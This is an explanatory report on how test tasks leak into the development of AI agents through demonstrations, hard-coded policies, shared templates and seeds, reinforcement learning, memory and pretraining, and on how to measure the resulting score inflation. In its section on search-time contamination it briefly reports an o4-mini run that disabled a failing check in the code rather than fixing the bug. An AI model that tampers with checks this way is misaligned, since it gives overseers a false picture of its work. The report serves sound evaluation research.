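# Overlap between training and test tasks in AI agent benchmarks, and rewriting tasks with language models to prevent it

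## Task configurations and what counts as leakage

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, reading what comes back and choosing the next action. A chatbot can explain an airline's change fees, but an agent can also look up the booking, read the fee and change the flight. The model only produces text. The code and prompts around it, called the scaffold, turn that text into actions. The scaffold lists the available tools, runs the calls the model writes and returns the results. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a website, a phone or a reservation database.

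An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in one or more environments, each with an automatic check for success. The usual score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes, and people use it to predict how the agent will do on other tasks. An airline that sees 80% expects roughly that rate with its own customers, whose requests are not in the benchmark. The prediction is unreliable if the developers trained or tuned the agent on tasks later used in the test, or on very similar ones, because the agent may then be repeating solutions that it could not have found on its own. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Information about the test can therefore be in the model's weights, or in a prompt that an engineer kept rewriting until the agent passed the test tasks.

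### The parts of one task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes an airline environment with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the records, and a written policy on matters such as baggage and cancellations. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single final state that the task's author marked as correct, and searches the agent's replies for any figures the customer needed. The agent can word its replies freely and look up records in any order, but one wrong booking fails the task.

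Much of what defines the task is therefore hidden from the agent at the start. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses airline tasks from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and describes their records as containing known facts about the account and booking, instructions for the customer, identifiers and evaluation criteria. The customer's opening message, such as "I need to cancel a booking", leaves out the account details, the identifiers and the conditions for success.

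A task configuration consists of the instruction, the starting state of the environment, the filled-in values and the success check for one such task. For example, the instruction might be "Move Ana Ruiz's flight from 3 May to 5 May if the fee is under $50". The filled-in values are the name, the two dates and the $50 limit. In the starting state, the database shows that Ana Ruiz holds a seat on 3 May, the 5 May flight has room and the change fee is $40. The check passes if she ends up with a seat on 5 May and a $40 charge, and no other record has changed. Raising the fee to $75 without changing the instruction creates a different configuration with a different right answer.

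Removing the values from the instruction leaves a template: "Move {name}'s flight from {old date} to {new date} if the fee is under {limit}". Templates are popular with benchmark builders because one piece of checking code can serve many tasks. Annotators for *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) wrote 241 templates for tasks on websites and filled them in to make 812 tasks, about 3.3 per template. Tasks from the same template can still need different steps. For example, "Create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" can involve Reddit's forms or GitLab's, depending on the values.

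Often a generator program fills the slots, and a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, determines the configuration. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) generates phone tasks from 116 templates this way. The seed sets the values, which determine the phone's starting state and the success criteria. The same seed gives the same configuration, so a training run and a test that both use seed 30 in the same generator share their tasks even if nobody copied a file.

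A benchmark's configuration count can mislead, because many configurations may be variants of the same problem. DigiWorld, the phone benchmark in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), has 387 task templates and over 4,300 filled-in versions of them. Combining each version with a set of app data, a visual theme and a starting screen gives more than 3.2 million configurations. The template count is a better estimate of how many different problems the benchmark contains.

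### Five relatives of the flight task

Suppose developers train an agent on the flight task until it succeeds reliably, then test it on one of the invented tasks below.

| Test task | Instruction | Change fee | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Move Ana Ruiz's flight from 3 May to 5 May if the fee is under $50 | $40 | Seat on 5 May, $40 charge |
| New values | Move Tom Okafor's flight from 11 June to 14 June if the fee is under $80 | $65 | Seat on 14 June, $65 charge |
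| Paraphrase | Ana Ruiz flies on 3 May. Put her on the 5 May flight instead, as long as the change costs less than $50 | $40 | Seat on 5 May, $40 charge |
| Must refuse | Move Ana Ruiz's flight from 3 May to 5 May if the fee is under $50 | $75 | No change to the booking, and an explanation |
| Other template | Add a checked bag to Ana Ruiz's booking and charge her saved card | None | One more bag, one charge |

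**Exact copy.** When the test task is identical to a training task, the agent could reuse everything, down to the flight number. D'Oro and colleagues built the extreme case, a script of about one megabyte that stores a leading model's successful run for each task and replays the clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark whose tasks each begin from one fixed state, the script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for the model it copied. On part of the phone benchmark MobileWorld, the script's lead was larger, 41.5% to 32.7%.

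A script that blindly replays a model's recorded actions can outscore the model because it replays only successful attempts. If the model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, the chance of recording at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task that the model solves 30% of the time, that chance is 97% within ten tries. This calculation assumes that the environment responds identically every time. A simulated customer does not, so a fixed script could fail in the airline task when the customer asks an unexpected question. But the check would still require the same booking change, so a model that remembered it would have most of the answer.

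**New values.** Remembering the flight number or date no longer helps, but the procedure still works: find the reservation, look up the fee, compare it with the limit, and rebook. On DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen vary, the replay script fell to 6.9%, compared with 45.7% for its source model. The tasks it still solved were mostly simple navigation, such as opening the contacts list. Blind replay therefore can't produce a high score there, but the result doesn't show how much a trained model could carry over, because a model, unlike a script, can learn the procedure.

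Whether that carry-over is a fault in the test depends on what the score is supposed to measure. An airline that wants an agent to handle date changes has good reason to train it on date changes, and new customers with new dates are a fair test. The same score would be poor evidence that the agent can handle kinds of request it wasn't trained on.

**Paraphrase.** A paraphrased task keeps the original's database and check, so an agent that recognises the request can reuse the whole solution. A program that searches for matching text may miss the overlap. The two tasks are semantic duplicates, meaning that they are worded differently but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Benchmarks contain such pairs by accident. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) gives an example from WebArena, where one template asks for the minimum travel time by car between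 two places and another asks for the estimated driving time. If the first were in training and the second in the test, the agent would be tested on a task it had effectively already trained on.

**Must refuse.** The instruction matches the training task word for word, but the agent should now refuse. Training on the earlier task therefore becomes a disadvantage, because an agent that repeats what worked will move the flight and fail. Real benchmarks include such tasks. In one of Yao and colleagues' airline tasks, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, and the agent has to decline and offer to cancel and rebook. Anthropic advises developers to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

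Some evidence suggests that agents stick to a remembered version of a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one, which is difficult to explain without earlier exposure. The paper also reports a replication on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, where Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker evidence, because an altered task may simply be harder.

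**Other template.** When the training and test tasks come from different templates, training can still help a lot by teaching the model how the tools behave, how the database identifies a customer and what the policy allows. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks of WebShop, a simulated online shop, and its success rate on the harder tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. The paper divided the tasks by difficulty, not by template, so some of the gain may come from training and test tasks that are more alike than changing a flight date and adding a checked bag.

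### The formal picture

Write π for the agent's policy, the rule by which the model and scaffold together pick the next action from the instruction and everything that has happened so far. For a configuration *c*, let *p*(π, *c*) be the probability that the agent passes the check. It is a probability because language models choose their words partly at random, and a simulated customer does too. For a set *C* of *n* configurations, the average success is

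S(π, *C*) = [*p*(π, *c*₁) + … + *p*(π, *c*ₙ)] / *n*

and a benchmark score is an estimate of S on the test set. Let *T* be that test set, and let *F* be a set of fresh configurations, which played no part in development and come from the population that the claim is about. Then

inflation = S(π, *T*) − S(π, *F*).

In a hypothetical test of 200 configurations, 80 also occurred in training. The agent solves 95% of those 80 and 60% of the other 120, for a score of 74%. If it would also solve 60% of fresh configurations, the score is inflated by 14 points, which is the share of overlapping tasks (0.4) times the agent's advantage on them (35 points). A small overlap can therefore inflate the score as much as a large one if the agent's advantage on the overlapping tasks is greater. The advantage can be negative on must-refuse tasks, so a test that mixes them with exact copies may show little overall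 inflation even though the agent is relying on memory for both.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, already has a model that fits task configurations. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, how actions change the state, and the reward. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the environment draws the context at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end, and that the context can be thought of as the task. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the context as a seed, an ID or a list of parameters that determines everything about the episode except which actions exist. In the game suite Procgen, for example, each seed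 produces one level, and the standard protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range.

A task configuration is a context in this sense, and the agent sees only part of it. The agent reads the instruction at once, learns the fee only by looking it up, and never sees the check. It therefore can't tell the exact copy from the must-refuse version until it queries the database.

Kirk and colleagues also define a generalisation gap, the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. It is the closest published measure to inflation. But when the training and test sets are identical, which is the worst case of leakage, the generalisation gap is always zero, while inflation could be very large because it compares results on the test with results on something new.

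Two of their cautions about the gap also apply to inflation. An agent that acts at random will probably show no inflation, so a low figure doesn't show that an agent is competent. If one set is harder than the other, the difference in scores will reflect that too. Chance can also change the difference considerably. Rawles and colleagues ran one agent on AndroidWorld with three different seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, so a gap of five points between one test set and one fresh set would be weak evidence of inflation.

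The choice of population matters just as much, because how general a claim a test can support depends on what its builders held out. After training on WebShop, the seven-billion-parameter model of Xi and colleagues gained 57.9 points on WebShop's test and an average of 4.75 points in four other environments. The first figure could support a claim about shopping tasks, but not one about agent skill in general.

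### What the word leakage covers

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) follows Sculley and colleagues in defining leakage broadly, as any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. For agent benchmarks, it is more useful to define leakage narrowly, as information about the test configurations reaching the agent during development, whether through training data or through the people who adjust the scaffold. Contamination is the special case in which the benchmark itself is in the training data.

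*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also distinguishes "benchleaking", where test examples enter training, from "benchmaxxing", where developers optimise for a benchmark using similar examples but not the test's own. Training on an exact copy of the flight task is benchleaking, while training on a thousand versions with new values, because the test is known to contain that template, is benchmaxxing. Both can inflate a score, but benchmaxxing does so only when the score is claimed to show ability beyond the template.

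Finding the answer online during the test is a separate problem called search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents retrieved copies of the benchmark with its answers for about 3% of questions, and that accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% when the site hosting the copies was blocked. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, notes that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so keeping training and test configurations apart does not prevent it. Tampering with the grader is also a separate problem, in which the agent passes the check without doing the task. In one run that CAISI reviewed, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled a failing check in the code instead of fixing the bug.

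## How test configurations reach the agent during development

Even if its model was never trained on test tasks, an agent can receive test configurations through its prompt, its scaffold's code or a store of past attempts. Who could detect this depends on the route. Anyone who reads the published code can find a test task in a prompt file, but only the developers know how often they checked the test score before choosing a prompt.

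### Demonstrations in the prompt

Scaffolds often place a few worked examples in the prompt before the task, a technique called few-shot prompting. The code published with τ-bench (also written TAU-bench) includes a few-shot agent, which loads example conversations from a file and adds them to the prompt before the model answers the customer.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran this agent on the airline tasks as part of a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks. After spending about $1,000 on the agent, they analysed the logs with Docent, a program that uses language models to search agent transcripts for behaviour the user describes. They found that the example file contained tasks from the test set and discarded the agent's results, which removed 12 of the 48 model-and-scaffold pairs from their log analysis.

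The leak occurred when the scaffold assembled the prompt, not through the model's weights, and it recurred in every run that used the file. It is unusually easy to trace because the model's input contains a test instruction and its solution. Comparing the file with the task list would have exposed the problem before the first run, but users had little reason to suspect a file from the benchmark's own repository.

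Kapoor and colleagues call the resulting accuracy figures meaningless. That is fair for overall accuracy, though the demonstrations probably affected some tasks more than others. A demonstration gives away the whole answer to the task it came from, but for any other airline task it only illustrates the procedure, as demonstrations are meant to. If enough test tasks were missing from the file, scoring those alone might have yielded some usable results from the runs.

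### Hand-written policies

An engineer who has read the test tasks can write solutions to them into the agent's scaffold. In mid-2024 a web agent called STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that STeP's developers had hard-coded fixed routines, called policies, for WebArena's own tasks. For example, several tasks involve a user's profile on the benchmark's copy of Reddit. STeP's routine reaches the profile by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, so the agent never has to find the link.

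This routine works for any user, so a test with new names would not expose it. It breaks if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help with tasks nobody wrote a routine for. Small weaknesses also add up, because an agent may call such routines dozens of times in one task. If each of 30 calls has a 1% chance of failing, at least one will fail in 26% of attempts.

Unlike WebArena's developers, STeP's developers wanted to combine policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the design makes sense for that purpose, but the leaderboard score is misleading for someone who wants an agent for other websites.

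Kapoor and colleagues consider this route more serious than contaminated training data. A hard-coded solution runs every time, whereas a model may not remember a task it saw in training. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many benchmarks. Hard-coding is also easier to detect if the scaffold is public, because the routines match the benchmark's tasks. If the scaffold is secret, an outsider with the transcripts can still check whether the agent goes straight to addresses that no page has shown it.

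### Random splits and reused seeds

Developers often create training and test sets by randomly dividing one pool of tasks. Each configuration then appears in only one set, but different tasks from the same template can appear in both. For example, if a random 80% of WebArena's tasks went into training, a test task from a three-task template would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of sharing its template with at least one training task.

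Training and test tasks can also share an environment. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) uses InterCode-SQL, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by querying a database. Of its 1,034 tasks, 800 were randomly assigned to training and 234 to the test. The agent must run queries to learn how a database is organised before it can answer. If a training question and a test question concern the same database, what the agent learned from the first could help it answer the second.

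In the same paper, a hand-built agent scored 73% without help and 84% when it was given the relevant parts of the database's structure. The 11-point difference suggests how large the advantage from a shared database could be, but it doesn't show that the trained agent had that advantage. Readers can check for shared templates and databases if they have both task lists, but not if they know only that the split was 800 to 234.

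Using the same generator seeds in both training and testing creates exact copies of tasks, although the task files may look unrelated. Comparing the seeds used by the training and test scripts can reveal the copies, if the scripts recorded them.

Matching seed numbers are harmless when the training and test tasks differ, because the same seed gives different configurations in, for example, a flight-booking exercise and a slider exercise. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) lists seeds 0 to 2 for its training tasks and 0 to 9 for its test tasks, but no task is on both lists, so the shared seeds are not evidence of leakage.

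The task names show a closer connection. In MiniWoB++, a collection of short web exercises, the training list includes the medium and hard versions of "click-tab-2", and the test list includes the easy version. In WorkArena, which tests office work in business software, six of the seven test tasks have names similar to those of training tasks. For example, the agent trains on "order-standard-laptop" and "sort-hardware-list", then is tested on "order-developer-laptop" and "sort-asset-list". Only "impersonation" has no obvious counterpart. Vattikonda and colleagues call the test tasks "entirely new". The individual tasks are new, but success on them is little evidence that the agent can do unrelated office work.

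*CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) uses separate templates and seeds for adapting the agent and for testing it. For its phone tasks, it uses seeds 30 to 34 for adaptation and seeds 40 to 42 for testing. It fixed this split before collecting any data. Using the same seeds for both would have been safe because the templates don't overlap, but separate seeds make the logs easier to check.

### Reinforcement learning on the test tasks

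A benchmark supplies the tasks, resettable environment, and automatic reward check that reinforcement learning needs. OSWorld has only 369 tasks, and several research teams have trained agents on some of them.

In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave an existing agent 16 attempts at each OSWorld task. They kept the 128 tasks that it solved at least once and trained on those, making 15 passes with eight attempts per task. When all eight attempts failed, the training program could replace one with a stored success on the same task. The agent's OSWorld score rose from 23.5% to 29.9%.

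If that score covers all 369 tasks, the 128 training tasks make up 35% of the test, and a rise of about 18 points on them alone would explain the full 6.4-point gain. Lu and colleagues also observe that training helped a lot on in-domain tasks and hardly at all on others, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from the 128 tasks.

Later papers describe similar arrangements, with varying precision:

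- *STEP* (2025) follows *ARPO* in taking 128 OSWorld tasks for training. It also trains on 43 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and it names OSWorld and AndroidWorld as its benchmarks.
- *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) trains only on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark built on OSWorld, and reports its main results there. It describes two other benchmarks as held out.
- Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, selected 222 OSWorld tasks "for training and evaluation", a phrase that could describe either two separate sets or one shared set.

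None of these descriptions proves that the final score includes the training tasks. *STEP*, for instance, may have tested on the 241 OSWorld tasks it left out of training. But a reader needs the lists of training and test tasks before treating such a score as evidence of performance on new tasks.

Other papers state explicitly that their training and test tasks are separate. *ANCHOR* (2026) generates training data from the solutions to some OSWorld tasks and always tests on others. *Android Coach* (2026) trains on 2,000 tasks, some made by randomising the values in AndroidWorld tasks, and removes overlaps with the test set by hand. If it removed only matching configurations, the training and test sets could still share templates.

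Training on test tasks changes the agent's weights, so its prompt and transcripts may look normal. The clearest evidence is the list of training tasks. Per-task scores also help, since a large gain confined to the trained tasks is suspicious. Training on test tasks can still allow a fair comparison between two training methods if both used the same tasks and the question is which method learns them faster. But comparing the resulting score with that of an agent that never trained on the benchmark is misleading.

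### Memory and stored examples

Some agents improve by saving past attempts, without any change to their weights. The agent built by Sarukkai and colleagues stores the goal, observations, reasoning and actions from each successful attempt. At each step of a new task, it retrieves the most similar attempts and adds them to the prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this raised success from 73% to 89%. The agent could draw on 3,500 training tasks, which were separate from the 134 test tasks.

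Retrieval makes even a small overlap dangerous. One leaked solution among thousands of training examples might barely affect a model's weights. But if the same solution is in a memory store, the agent is very likely to retrieve it when attempting the task it solves, because the solution resembles that task more than any other.

Sarukkai and colleagues distinguish three ways in which published agents treat training and test tasks.

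In **single-task optimisation**, the agent tries the same task repeatedly and uses its earlier failures to improve. This is reasonable if the claim is that the agent eventually succeeds, but the result isn't comparable with a score from one attempt. Retries raise the score even when the agent learns nothing between them. In ALFWorld, the baseline agent solved 73% of tasks on one attempt, and 96% when it had five independent attempts and any success counted.

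In **mixed train-test evaluation**, the agent makes several passes over one dataset, so attempts at some test tasks can help with others. The paper's example is RAP, an agent that retrieves past experiences when planning. With such memory, task order matters even on the first pass, because a task can benefit from an earlier one made from the same template. By the next pass, the agent's memory may contain the solution to the task itself.

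Under **full train-test separation**, the agent learns only from designated training tasks and is then tested on different ones. Sarukkai and colleagues place their own agent in this category, along with three others that turn training attempts into written rules or manuals. This separation keeps exact copies of training tasks out of the test, but not closely related tasks, as the random split of InterCode-SQL shows.

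The developers can detect a leak by checking what the agent retrieved, most obviously if a stored goal is identical to the current one. Inspecting the code or weights would not reveal the leak, because entries are added to the memory while the agent runs. For the same reason, anyone repeating a test to estimate its random error needs to restore the memory to its original state before each run.

An agent's changes to the environment can also accidentally carry over to later agents. In WorkArena, Vattikonda and colleagues saw an agent with administrator rights add a shortcut to its homepage instead of navigating to an order form. The change persisted and caused failures for later agents, but a leftover shortcut could also help them.

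### Choosing prompts and checkpoints by test score

The test can also leak through its scores. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, runs each on a 100-task test and publishes the best result. If every prompt has a true success rate of 50%, each score has a standard error of five points, and the best of the 20 will on average be about nine points too high. This assumes that the errors are independent and the tasks equally hard. With a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks, chance would matter less.

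This can happen even if the team puts no test task into a prompt. If an engineer also reads the transcripts of failed runs and adds advice to fix the failures, the prompt starts to include content from the test as well.

The same problem arises when developers choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Vattikonda and colleagues selected checkpoints by their scores on "held-out goals", meaning training tasks with new seeds. They averaged three neighbouring scores to reduce the role of luck, then reported the selected checkpoint's own score on those goals, which is therefore probably somewhat high. But selection can't explain most of the improvement, because the small Llama model went from 29.5% to 67.2% on MiniWoB++, far more than luck in choosing a checkpoint would normally produce. Scores on held-out tasks are less exposed to this bias because they weren't used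 to choose the checkpoint.

Developers often have no tasks to tune on except the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 17 agent benchmarks for *AI Agents That Matter* and found that seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

This selection may leave no trace in the final model or its transcripts. The evidence is in the team's record of experiments, which shows how many versions it tried and which scores it saw before choosing one. A leaderboard operator can count submissions, but if the test is public, the team can also run it privately as often as it likes.

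### Public tasks in pretraining

A model may have seen the test before anyone starts building the agent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on resolved bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The original repair is still online, so a company collecting code for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, can include it without noticing that it belongs to a benchmark.

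OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tasks and to models' exposure to the benchmark during training.

Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name would fail.

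OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models then in use, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to look for signs that they had already seen the tasks. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the official repairs and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

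The two problems make each other worse, because a test that demands an unmentioned name is almost impossible to pass from the description but easy for a model that remembers the repair. One of the first signs of contamination that OpenAI saw in its own models was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

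This kind of recall is useful evidence because the reasoning contains a fact that the task did not supply, but it doesn't show where the model learned it. The model could have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, so removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data might not have helped.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning method found fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model reproduced a complete repair. This is direct evidence of less contamination, though models may have memorized material that the questions did not reveal.

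Lower scores on SWE-bench Pro don't show how much leakage raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model scores 80% on Verified and 60% on Pro. Memory might have added 20 points to the Verified score, or the Pro tasks might be harder. The faulty tests also affect the gap, because they lower the Verified score of a model that doesn't remember the repairs.

### What a private test set blocks

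Keeping the test tasks secret is the obvious remedy, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it stops only one of five types of contamination. They classify contamination by the remedy that fails to prevent it:

- **Direct:** the test item itself reached training, even if someone had reworded it. A private test set prevents this as long as it stays private.
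- **Derivative:** training included the material behind the item, such as the release notes for a software change.
- **Temporal:** the item asks the model to predict or work out something that had become known by the time its training data ended.
- **Distributional:** the item is new, but training covered its pattern so well that the model can avoid the intended reasoning. A new flight change from a familiar template is an example.
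- **Acquired:** the agent obtains the answer during the test, for instance by finding it online.

For borderline cases of direct contamination, Angulo and colleagues ask whether holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure. The discussion below extends that question from training data to the whole agent.

| Route | Type | Does a private test set block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks used as demonstrations | Direct | Yes |
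| Policies written for test tasks | Direct or distributional | It hides the tasks, but developers can still write routines for a known site or template |
| Random split of one pool | Distributional | No, if the private tasks have siblings in training |
| Reused seeds | Direct | Yes, if the seeds are secret and training did not happen to use them |
| Reinforcement learning on test tasks | Direct | Yes |
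| Memory and stored examples | Direct or acquired | It protects the store before the test, but not from test tasks saved during it |
| Choosing versions by test score | Outside the five types | Only if the operator also limits how many scores developers see |
| Public tasks in pretraining | Direct or derivative | It protects the tasks, but not the public material behind them |

The scheme does not cover choosing versions by test score, because developers can use a score to guide their work without seeing any test item or answer. They could still make the 20-prompt error on a secret test if it allowed unlimited submissions.

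For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing details such as names and numbers while still testing the same skill, then reporting scores on both versions. For acquired contamination, they recommend removing answers from the environment, isolating it from the internet and reviewing transcripts. Web access can differ between runs, so they want evaluators to document these controls with each score rather than once for the whole benchmark.

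Published reports seldom give enough detail to tell how test configurations could have reached the agent. In an audit of 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, Angulo and colleagues found that 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The exact percentages are uncertain because the two people coding the documents often disagreed, especially about whether acquired contamination applied.

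## Measuring how much shared configurations raise a score

Anyone with both task lists can count how many test tasks share a template with training tasks, but that count doesn't measure how much the sharing raised the score. Training may have taught the agent a routine for each template, and its success rate would then fall sharply on new templates. Or it may have taught the agent how the website works, which helps with any template. To tell which happened, developers need separate scores for tasks whose template occurs in training (seen-template tasks) and tasks whose template does not (unseen-template tasks).

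### The difference of gains

The most useful measure compares how much each group improved:

D = (seen after − seen before) − (unseen after − unseen before)

"Before" and "after" are the success rates of the same agent before and after training. Here is an invented example:

| Test tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen-template | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Unseen-template | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

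The trained agent scores 20 points higher on seen templates than on unseen ones. Ten points of that gap existed before training because the unseen templates happened to be harder, so D is the remaining 10 points. The agent also gained 20 points on the unseen templates, so that part of its improvement carried over to them.

If 70% of the test tasks use templates seen in training, the agent's overall score is 54%. If both groups had gained 20 points, it would have been 47%. Template sharing therefore accounts for 7 points, which is D times the share of tasks with seen templates. Those 7 points count as inflation only if the score is meant to predict success on new kinds of request.

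Without the baseline, a developer would estimate the advantage at 20 points instead of 10. A developer could also underestimate it. If the unseen templates had been easier, the two groups might have scored the same after training even though the agent relied heavily on familiar templates.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a seed determines each level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on new ones. One generator produced all the levels at random, so the new levels were no harder on average. The gap between scores on training and new levels therefore directly measured the advantage of having seen a level, without the need for a baseline. The gap shrank as the training set grew, but it was substantial below 4,000 levels and had not disappeared at 16,000.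 In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games with up to 100,000 levels, and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000.

Those agents learned each game from scratch, so the numbers don't apply to language models. The levels of one game are also more like one template filled with new values than like different templates. In a web benchmark, people write the templates one at a time, and the seen and unseen ones may not be equally hard, so the baseline matters there.

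D is less reliable when scores are near 0% or 100%. It assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of points without sharing, but a group that starts high has less room to improve. Xi and colleagues trained a model on only the easier WebShop tasks, and its score rose 44.0 points on easy test tasks, from 44.1%, and 60.1 points on hard ones, from 17.4%. Treating "easy" as the seen group gives a D of −16, even though training on easy tasks surely didn't harm the model's results on them.

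The same paper contains a way around this, because Xi and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on only the hard tasks. Both models took the same test:

| Training tasks | Easy test tasks | Hard test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| Hard | 87.9% | 81.4% |

Training on the matching group raised the score by 0.2 points on the easy tasks and 3.9 on the hard ones. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes the difference in starting level but requires a second training run. However, the groups were divided by difficulty, so the result provides little information about new templates.

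### Uncertainty over templates

An agent that can't find the list of commits on GitLab will fail every task that asks for a number of commits. Tasks from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so a second task from the same template adds less information than a task from a new one. If each template has *m* tasks and the correlation between their results is ρ, then *n* tasks carry about as much information as

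*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Vattikonda and colleagues test web agents on seven WorkArena tasks with ten seeds each, which makes 70 configurations. With a correlation of 0.5, an assumed figure, those 70 are worth about 13 independent tasks. Using 100 seeds instead of ten would raise that only to 14.

A simple way to get a realistic interval for D is to resample the templates. A program draws templates at random with replacement, keeps all the tasks from each one along with their before-and-after results, and computes D. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Resampling single tasks instead would treat tasks from the same template as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. With only a handful of templates, even resampling templates is unreliable, and reporting the gain for each template is more informative.

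### WebArena-Lite

Papers on training web agents often train on 647 WebArena tasks and test on the other 165, a human-verified set called WebArena-Lite. For example, *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the 647 tasks to raise Llama-3.1-8B's score on WebArena-Lite from 8.5% to 44.8%. OpenAI's o3, without this training, scored 39.4%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* that 117 of the 165 test tasks in this split share a template with training tasks, and 48 do not. For example, they treat finding "the top-1 best-selling product in 2022" and finding "the top-3 best-selling product in 2023" as tasks from the same template.

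Seen-template tasks make up 71% of the test, so an overall score can conceal very different results. The trained Llama model solved 74 of the 165 tasks, which could be 63% of the seen-template tasks and none of the others, or 22% of the seen-template tasks and all of the others. It beat o3 by nine tasks, and an advantage of about eight points on seen templates would be enough to produce that lead. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the smaller model is the better agent on new kinds of web task. Wei and colleagues do show that training helped a great deal, because shared templates alone could not plausibly account for a 36-point gain, but how much the model improved on the other tasks is unknown.

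Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model to help a GPT-4o agent, which they did not train. The smaller model reads each web page first, picks out the parts that matter for the task and explains what they do. It learned from 363 successful attempts at the training tasks. They report that with this help, GPT-4o's success rate rose by about six points on both seen-template and unseen-template tasks, so D was roughly zero.

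This is the most direct evidence available on WebArena-Lite, and it suggests that at least some training carries over fully to new templates. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute this to their model having learned what the buttons, menus and text boxes on these sites do, since tasks from different templates use the same ones.

The result is much less precise than the two matching figures suggest. Six points is about seven of the 117 tasks and three of the 48. If one task in five changed from failure to success or the reverse, a 95% interval for D would extend about 15 points either way, even with all tasks treated as independent. An advantage of ten points on seen templates could easily have gone unnoticed.

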